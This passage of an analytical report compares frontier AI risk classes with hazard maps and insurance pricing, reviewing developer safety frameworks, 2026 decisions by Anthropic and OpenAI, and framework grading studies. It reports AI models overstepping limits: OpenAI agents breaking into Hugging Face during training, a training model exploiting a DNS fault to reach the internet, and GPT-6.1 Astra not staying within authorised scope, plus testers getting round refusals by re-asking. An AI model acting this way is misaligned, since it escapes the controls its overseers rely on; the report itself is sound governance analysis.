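A developer can raise the hazard in a day by releasing a model, or lower it by withdrawing one, so a mapmaker has to predict business decisions to forecast the hazard. The mapped company also controls most of the relevant data. Anthropic let METR see unreleased results and interview staff, but kept the right to censor confidential information. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

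Developers' control over the hazard is also an advantage, because they can fix a dangerous model, whereas a town cannot move a fault. A risk class should therefore include the conditions that would change it, as in "High while anyone can use the model, lower if only vetted security firms can." The developer then knows what to change, which it would not learn from "High" alone.

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can seek out the weakest target, which makes averages misleading. Suppose five equally capable models are available, and the safeguards on four of them block 99% of harmful requests, while those on the fifth block only half. The average is 89%, but an attacker can try all five models and settle on the fifth, so the relevant figure is closer to 50%. A classification that rates each model separately will miss this unless someone also tracks the weakest model available. Attackers also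 learn, so a safeguard that held during testing may fail a month later against a new technique.

### A model has no location

A flood map can assign a hazard to a street because the hazard depends on where the street is relative to the river. An AI model can run anywhere with suitable computers, and its users can attack systems on the other side of the world, so the exposure extends beyond the developer's home country and customers. Many organisations also rely on the same few models, so a single failure can cause losses in many places at once.

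Copying matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. AISI notes that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards inside the model are also often easy to remove. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers just asked again a few times. Theft of a closed model's weights would cause the same problem.

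A developer can correct a closed model's risk class after release and add precautions to match. For an open model, the correction would come too late to do much good. Whoever classifies an open model should therefore assume from the start that users will remove its safeguards and connect it to better tools than exist today.

### Publishing a class changes behaviour

Publishing an AI model's risk class could change the hazard itself, whereas the flood scores on Redfin changed which houses people bid on but couldn't affect flooding. Thieves would learn which model is most worth stealing, and system administrators would learn that they should patch faster. A developer might also adjust a model until it scored just below a threshold, leaving it almost as dangerous as before.

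A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If a developer announces a Critical model, operators fix their servers, and no attack follows, it will be hard to tell whether the class was wrong or the warning worked. Anyone who later checks the classification against events needs a record of the precautions people took after the announcement. The effect of announcements on people's behaviour is a reason to leave out details that would mainly help an attacker, but it doesn't seem a good reason to keep classes secret, since secrecy would also keep the warning from operators who need to patch.

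### Natural hazards are not fixed either

Defenders of the map comparison can reply that natural hazards also change. A warmer climate changes how often floods and fires occur. A levee can encourage people to build on the floodplain behind it, which adds to the damage if water comes over the top. Mapmakers have not always kept up with such changes. Gao says major catastrophe models often take more than two years to develop, and that slow updates make it hard for insurers to account for the changing climate.

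Hazard maps also change when scientists' understanding changes, even if the hazard itself does not. *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey's earthquake shaking hazard forecasts* (2026) examines six editions of the American earthquake model from 1996 to 2023, a period in which that understanding changed considerably. Most of these examples involve change over decades, but the best evidence for the reply comes from Oklahoma, where companies' activities changed the hazard within a few years.

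Oil and gas producers in the central United States pumped waste water into deep wells, and the added pressure allowed some old faults to slip. The region averaged 24 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year from 1973 to 2008. In 2015 it had 1,010, according to USGS (2016). The 2014 national hazard model covered only natural earthquakes and did not account for the increase.

*Incorporating induced seismicity in the 2014 United States National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2015) explained that the usual 50-year map would not work for induced earthquakes because their rate varies with economic forces and public policy. In March 2016, the US Geological Survey published its first one-year forecast instead.

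*Seismic Hazard Forecast for 2016 and Sensitivity Study* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2017) describes how the forecast worked. The scientists relied mostly on earthquakes from the previous two years and assumed that the next year would be similar. Experts disagreed about which earthquakes people had caused, so the forecast averaged two models. One treated earthquakes inside 21 zones as caused, or possibly caused, by waste water, and the other treated all earthquakes alike. The scientists could not include injection rates because the industry's data were not available in a usable form. The paper states that the forecast "expires at the end of 2016".

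About 7 million people lived or worked in areas where these earthquakes could cause damage. In parts of Oklahoma and Kansas, the chance of damaging shaking that year was 5% to 12%, similar to parts of California. Most of the expected damage was cracked plaster and masonry.

USGS then checked the forecast against what happened. *USGS's 2018 One-Year Model* reports that all 21 of Oklahoma's earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 2016 fell within the area of highest hazard. This was a fairly easy test, since the forecast placed the highest hazard where earthquakes had recently occurred. The forecast had also marked north Texas and north Arkansas as hazardous, but neither had an earthquake of magnitude 2.7 or more.

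USGS (2017) said the likely reason was a decline in injection, after Oklahoma officials restricted it and low oil prices reduced drilling. The second forecast, which reflected this decline, put the number of people at risk from these earthquakes at 3.5 million. It used the same method as the first with another year of data, so readers could compare the two directly. A third forecast followed in 2018. USGS has made none since, though *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2023) says the agency may reconsider if earthquake rates rise sharply again.

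The forecasts did not enter the national building codes. In 2016 the code committees were still deciding whether to include earthquakes caused by industry, and a year later the codes covered only natural ones. *USGS's 2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model*, the edition now used for codes and insurance rates, also leaves out earthquakes caused by industry. Petersen, Shumway and colleagues explain that these earthquakes are generally temporary and that their rate can change quickly when people act to reduce it.

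That decision is defensible because a building may stand for 50 years, long after the pumping has stopped. But it left a gap in the building codes while the pumping continued. Mark Petersen, who led the mapping project, said in 2017 that there was specific concern about places where the forecast hazard exceeded what the codes allowed for. The forecasts were more useful to people who could act sooner. Engineers used the 2016 edition to check bridges and pipelines, insurance modellers used its data, and the US Army Corps of Engineers used it in safety guidance for some of its facilities.

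The Oklahoma case shows that mapmakers can handle a hazard that companies create, provided each forecast covers a short period and then expires. This would be harder to do for frontier AI, partly because the Oklahoma mapmakers had thousands of small earthquakes a year to learn from. Also, if a hazard doubles every year, a forecast for next year based on the average of the last two will be too low by a factor of about 2.7, so even a one-year AI forecast would need an explicit assumption about growth.

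### Cyber and terrorism loss models

Models of cyberattacks and terrorism are closer comparisons in some respects, because they also deal with people who choose their targets. Carpenter and colleagues take a simple version from the insurance literature. If N attacks happen in a period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The modeller treats the number of attacks in a year, N, as random with a steady average rate, and draws each loss from the same distribution. If there are two attacks a year on average and each causes $100 million in losses, the expected loss is $200 million a year. The rate can grow over time in more complex models, but the modeller still needs to know what an attack might look like before estimating its cost.

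Cyber models suit the misuse of AI for hacking fairly well, because there are many past attacks to study and AI changes how often attacks happen and how well they work. But Homeland Security Newswire reports Eling's view that AI risk isn't just another kind of cyber risk, because a system can cause losses through bad predictions or biased decisions without being attacked. A cyber model built from a list of attacks would leave out these losses. Lawyers may also struggle to establish who was responsible for them.

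Terrorism models are more useful for rare disasters. Under an American insurance programme, the government describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind specified. Each insurer could work out which of its customers were in the affected area. Insurers had to estimate the damage, but not how likely the attack was.

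Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this method to frontier AI and add probabilities. One group would write detailed scenarios, and independent underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The two groups would repeat the process to identify more events that nobody had imagined. Separating the groups seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a frightening scenario may come to think it likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to curb excessive pessimism about implausible scenarios.

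The estimates of loss would probably be much better than the estimates of probability. An underwriter can count the customers who use a certain web server, but has little basis for choosing between a 0.1% and a 1% chance that an AI model will help someone attack all of them. An AI scenario also has no physical location that insurers could use to work out which customers would suffer, so its writers would have to specify the software under attack and how many days pass before operators install a fix. People who classify AI systems could use the loss estimates straight away and treat the probabilities as rough guesses until they can be checked.

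### Designing a class for a moving hazard

Every class should have an expiry date. For cyber capabilities, three months would be a cautious starting point, because open models trail frontier models by roughly three to seven months. The class should lapse on that date even if no replacement is ready. The developer could then apply the next higher class's precautions until it finishes the reassessment, which would give it a reason to finish on time.

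A short check could usually replace a full assessment every 90 days. OpenAI took 25 days to move from a provisional to a final class for Astra, and repeating that each time would take up more than a quarter of the year for one model. If the model has no new tools or training, its safeguards still hold against recent attacks, and no comparable open model has appeared, the developer could renew the class and publish its reasons.

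Some events should trigger a reassessment before the expiry date:

- further training, new tools or a much larger group of users
- theft or publication of the model's weights
- a new way round its safeguards
- a serious incident, or an open model that matches its dangerous abilities

Trends can also be triggers. Mueller and Shumway (2023), in *Induced seismicity and its impact on existing seismic hazard analysis*, developed a way to map the ratio of earthquake rates over six months to those in the previous five years. An AI version could compare confirmed AI-assisted attacks in the latest quarter with those in earlier quarters. It would need consistent reporting, because otherwise an increase in reports would look like an increase in attacks.

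Assessors should also classify a model together with its safeguards and setting. The same model might belong in a low class when twenty vetted security firms use it under supervision, in a higher one when the public can use it with safeguards, and in the highest when anyone can download it. Assessors should publish the model's raw capability alongside these classes, because safeguards can fail and a thief would get the model without most of them.

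Class definitions should change much less often than the classes assigned to individual models. USGS kept its method the same from 2016 to 2018 while the results changed, so readers could tell that a lower number meant a lower hazard. If an AI developer rewrites its thresholds whenever it reassesses its models, outsiders won't know whether a model moved to a lower class because it became safer or only because the thresholds changed.

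## What developers do when a class is reached

Most safety frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place before going further with a model that reaches a certain class. These include security safeguards, such as controls that make the model's weights harder to steal, and deployment safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests or limits on who can use the model.

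A complete promise needs two thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* defines a "key risk indicator" as a measurable proxy for how risky the model is, and a "key control indicator" as a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the developer should pause.

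Suppose a developer promises to release any model scoring above 60% on a virology test only if its filters stop 99% of harmful requests in trials by outsiders. The developer could not yet release a model that scores 70% and has filters that stop 95%. Anyone who knew a model's test score and the percentage of harmful requests its filters stopped could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

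Developers' actual promises are looser. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model classified as High or Critical, which leaves much room for disagreement about what is sufficient. Its leadership can also reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee oversees the decision.

### Eight decisions and their triggers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Here the policy worked much as its designers intended, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in response to a finding about capability and still released the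 model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, is harder to explain by risk class. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some for less than $50 per run. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held the model back from February to June 2026. Anthropic's February policy has no separate cyber threshold, so the delay was probably a judgement about this one model.

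OpenAI's first response to Astra followed from a risk class. On 7 August 2026, when the company could not rule out that the model was Critical, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* reports. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slower development as a requirement of the framework.

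It is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls. OpenAI could reply that Critical was still only a possibility and that it was already tightening its controls. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the framework did not specify how much of the promise applies to a provisional class.

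OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links Astra's stronger protections against harmful cyber actions directly to its Critical class. The company also restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training in August. On 18 August the company said it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest planned run on hold. It attributed its new measures to the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. Fortune (2026) quoted the company that day as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, however, Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused training in response to the break-in, and that the evidence about Astra had led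 to the security restrictions. The break-in and the evidence about Astra probably both contributed to the pause.

The August measures also included closer monitoring of models during training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, this monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A conditional promise likewise gives no protection if the developer doesn't realise that the condition has been met.

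In September a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including this one.

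OpenAI also tested the new monitoring by replaying the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken in. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring with that attack in mind.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a vaguer reason, that the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The model's capability class doesn't explain the decision, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had released the original Astra, which was in its highest class.

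Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

| Date | Decision | Trigger |
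|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Class |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Judgement about its cyber ability |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI stops Astra work that misses new security requirements | Provisional class |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and holds its largest run | Incident and provisional class |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra with restricted cyber access | Class |
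| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | General judgement |

Reaching a class was the only trigger for three of the eight decisions. In those cases the developer added safeguards or limited access, and both models involved were released. The longest delays, for Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model, had other causes.

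These are only the decisions that made news, and the companies supplied most of the explanations, so three in eight is not an estimate of how often classes affect what developers do. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High also changed its precautions but got much less publicity. If a developer has its safeguards ready in time, a conditional promise can work without causing any delay for the press to report.

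Still, capability classes seem to leave a gap, because they measure what a model can do, and the September decisions concerned what OpenAI's models did, or tried to do, without permission. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. These reviews can catch a badly behaved model in any class, although OpenAI decides which models pass.

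### How the promises change

Developers can rewrite their conditional promises, and Anthropic did so before it applied ASL-3. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4 had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

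That change may have been reasonable, since it is hard to design tests for models that don't exist yet. But it was easy to miss, because Anthropic's public version history did not highlight the dropped commitment and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives two of the company's reasons. One is that if Anthropic paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The other is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

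The first reason depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development, which the company is badly placed to judge. It would also justify almost any weakening of the policy, as long as a less careful rival was close behind.

The second reason is more persuasive, since any company that classifies its own models faces the same temptation. However, dropping the pause makes it easier to declare honestly that a model has reached the threshold partly because the declaration then has fewer consequences. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside evaluator decide when a model had reached the threshold.

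The Future of Life Institute index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It quotes expert reviewers who call this a "moving goalpost", and it recommends that Anthropic reverse its change.

In June 2026, four months after the rewrite, Anthropic argued that developers should build a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This is consistent with its reasons for dropping the old pledge, because rivals that paused at the same time could not take the lead. No company had committed to going first, and the Future of Life Institute objects that such proposals, from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

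OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a sensible argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to, while legitimate customers still face refusals and delays. But this reasoning causes problems when several companies follow it.

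Suppose criminals carry out one serious attack a year when every capable model has good safeguards, ten if one company drops them, and eleven if a second company follows. The second company can truthfully say it has added only one attack a year. But if either company then restores its safeguards alone, the number falls only to ten, because criminals can use the other company's model. It returns to one only if both companies restore their safeguards.

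*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. OpenAI's conditions would slow this, but a company can stay slightly better than its worst rival while both get worse. A fixed minimum that doesn't depend on rivals' behaviour would work better.

Developers will sometimes need to change their promises, because the original ones were partly guesswork. When they publish a new version, it would help if they listed every commitment they had removed or weakened, gave a reason for each change, and explained what the old version would have required for their current models. Readers could then tell whether a developer was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

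### Grading the frameworks

In the December 2025 study of frameworks, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

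The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is probably the most useful result. A developer can fairly say that it is too early to hold it to the standards of a nuclear plant, but it will find it harder to explain why it can't do what its competitors already do. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without any new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

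No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

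The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. The criteria follow a risk management framework from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and others, so a company that managed risk well in some other way could get a low score. The study graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced two months later.

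The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than documents. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including the tests they run, how they protect whistleblowers and the harm their products cause now. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the final grades are averages.

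| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

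The five companies that answered the institute's survey also took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud means very little. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

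Both projects rank Anthropic first, which suggests that its documents are more detailed than most, but neither ranking shows how the company will behave. Anthropic held back Mythos although its policy had no cyber class that required it to, and a grader looking for written commitments would have given it no credit for that. Someone reading OpenAI's framework in early July could not have learned from it that the company wasn't monitoring the model that was about to break into Hugging Face.

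A better grading scheme would also check whether developers did what they promised. For each model, a grader could record its class, the safeguards the framework required, the date the developer had them working, and the release date. The Astra case would supply some of this information. For many other models, developers have not published enough to establish the last three items with confidence, and the grader would have to count that against the developers.

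### Anthropic's voluntary steps

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several new precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps towards principles he wants the law to impose on all frontier developers. He still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down enough to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not do so. This too is a conditional promise, but he gives no class or test for deciding when the condition has been met.

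Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining to give itself time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

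Anthropic has also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it continued testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

A six-week delay is a meaningful concession if, as Amodei argues, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though it is less impressive than the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

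In the most unusual step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine each model before using it to help build the next one. La Nación relays a comparison of the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

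A rough calculation shows how much the wait would slow Anthropic down. Suppose a new model lets researchers do capability work s times as fast as they could with the old one. They can keep using the old model during the wait, and what they achieve in those 14 days would have taken 14/s days with the new one. The wait therefore costs:

14 × (1 − 1/s) days

The rule sets the developer back about 2.3 days if the new model makes the work 20% faster, and seven days if it doubles the speed. The developer therefore loses the most time after a large jump in ability, when caution is most useful, but never more than two weeks.

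Fourteen days is also short for a safety check. OpenAI took 25 days to decide Astra's cyber class, and the most important tests are often slow. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so he evidently doesn't think two weeks is enough in the long run.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Tech Trenches also criticizes the 14-day wait because Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check it or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

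The objection is strong but not quite complete. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to postpone pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, which is why even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. No comparable document supports the 14-day wait.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. That is a good reason to want someone else to check its precautions, though it doesn't make them insincere. Amodei largely agrees. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission in September that Anthropic still chooses what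 its safety reports "include and omit".

Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and has begun to do so. The blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment but argues that developers are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's review of Anthropic had the same problem, since the company cut confidential evidence from it.

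An evaluator could check the 14-day wait without publishing any trade secrets. It would need the date training ended, a log of every job that used the new model in the following two weeks, and the purpose of each job. Computers can record the first two automatically. Purpose is harder to establish, because research that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at engineering. The evaluator would have to read a sample of the jobs Anthropic labelled as safety work and publish how many it would have labelled differently.

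## How insurers use and build risk classes

Unlike most people who classify AI models today, insurers have to pay when they underestimate how dangerous a model is. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insurers therefore have a better reason to judge AI risks accurately than companies that sell AI testing, which have little money at stake in their verdicts. The paper's 37 authors come from insurers, AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

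### From an application to a price

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a customer and on what terms. Suppose a bank wants cover for an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can move money between their accounts.

The underwriter starts with the exposure: how many customers the agent serves, what it can do without a person's approval, and which systems it connects to. Trout and colleagues would also check whether the bank's staff know basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, which the bank's agent breaks, an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes.

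Next, the underwriter estimates how often the agent will cause a loss (frequency) and how much each loss will cost (severity). For car accidents, both estimates come from past claims. AI has few past claims, so Trout and colleagues suggest giving the agent realistic tasks to see how often it fails, and having testers attack it to see how badly it fails. Insurers can also estimate some costs from older kinds of claims. For example, bad financial advice does about as much damage whether it comes from a person or a machine.

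The underwriter then sets a limit, which is the most the policy will pay, and exclusions, which are losses it won't pay for at all. After that comes the price, or premium. In simplified form, the paper's formula is:

Premium = (probability × severity × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments allow for the agent's safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that many customers will claim at once.

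Finally, the insurer can require controls, such as human approval of large transfers, or charge less to customers who have them. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

### Pricing a $50 million policy

An insurer might sell a policy that pays $50 million if a particular disaster happens and nothing otherwise. If the insurer wants a 20% profit margin and we ignore its running costs, the price depends only on the yearly chance of the disaster.

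| Yearly chance of a full loss | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| 0.5% | $250,000 | $312,500 |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

Suppose three customers face these three chances, and all use models in the same "High" class. The right premium for one is twenty times that for another, so an insurer cannot set a price from the class alone.

An insurer that charged everyone the average expected loss would lose many of its safest customers. With equal numbers of each type of customer, that average is about $433,000, nearly nine times the safest customers' own expected loss. If they all left, the average would rise to $625,000, which might drive out the middle group and leave the insurer with only the most dangerous customers. Insurers call this adverse selection. It happens when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does, which is likely if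 they have tested the model and the insurer hasn't.

Claims would eventually separate the three groups, but slowly. Ruling out a 2% annual chance of a loss at 95% confidence takes about 150 loss-free policy-years (one policy in force for one year). Ruling out 0.5% takes about 600, and 0.1% about 3,000. An insurer with 150 similar customers could collect 150 policy-years in a single year. But if all 150 customers rely on the same AI model, their losses aren't independent, and a year without losses is much weaker evidence.

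A risk class still helps an underwriter judge how severe a loss could be and which controls to check. If a model is in a high cyber class, the underwriter knows that an agent built on it might break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and can ask whether the safeguards for that class are in place.

The class leaves out how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. A model in the lowest class can make these mistakes, and they have caused many of the losses so far. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company.

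The class also doesn't account for how the system is used. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Even if both use the same model and safeguards, an underwriter should charge very different premiums for them.

### From a capability to an expected loss

Before insurers can price a capability, somebody has to estimate how much money people will lose because a model has it. SaferAI, which also graded the developers' safety frameworks, has tried this for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks each type of attack into steps and uses AI test scores to estimate how likely attackers are to complete each one. It combines these estimates in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one, such as a test score, changes the others.

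In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt an attack 50 times a year. The attack has three necessary steps and costs the victim $2 million if it succeeds. Without AI, the criminals complete the steps 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, so 12% of attempts succeed and the expected loss is $12 million a year. If AI raises each success rate by 20 percentage points, about 34% of attempts succeed and the expected loss nearly triples to $33.6 million.

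Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, or weak, with a 30% chance at each. Multiplying the average chance of 60% per step gives 22% for the whole attack. But a strong model completes the attack 73% of the time and a weak one 3%, so the overall chance is 38%. SaferAI's approach reduces this error by tying all the steps to the same test scores, which help to show whether the model is strong or weak.

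The models estimate expected yearly losses for two cases. In one, attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI available at the time of writing. In the other, they have an AI at the top of the models' capability scale, meaning it can complete a particular task from each of two cyber benchmarks. Like the developers' own tests, this scale will need harder tasks as AI improves.

An insurer would also have to adjust the results, because the models assume that attackers completely bypass the developer's safeguards, and they count everyone's losses, while an insurer covers only its own customers' losses. The models' main advantage is that anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see the effect on the total. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends the same technique for setting developers' thresholds, but acknowledges that it has important limitations.

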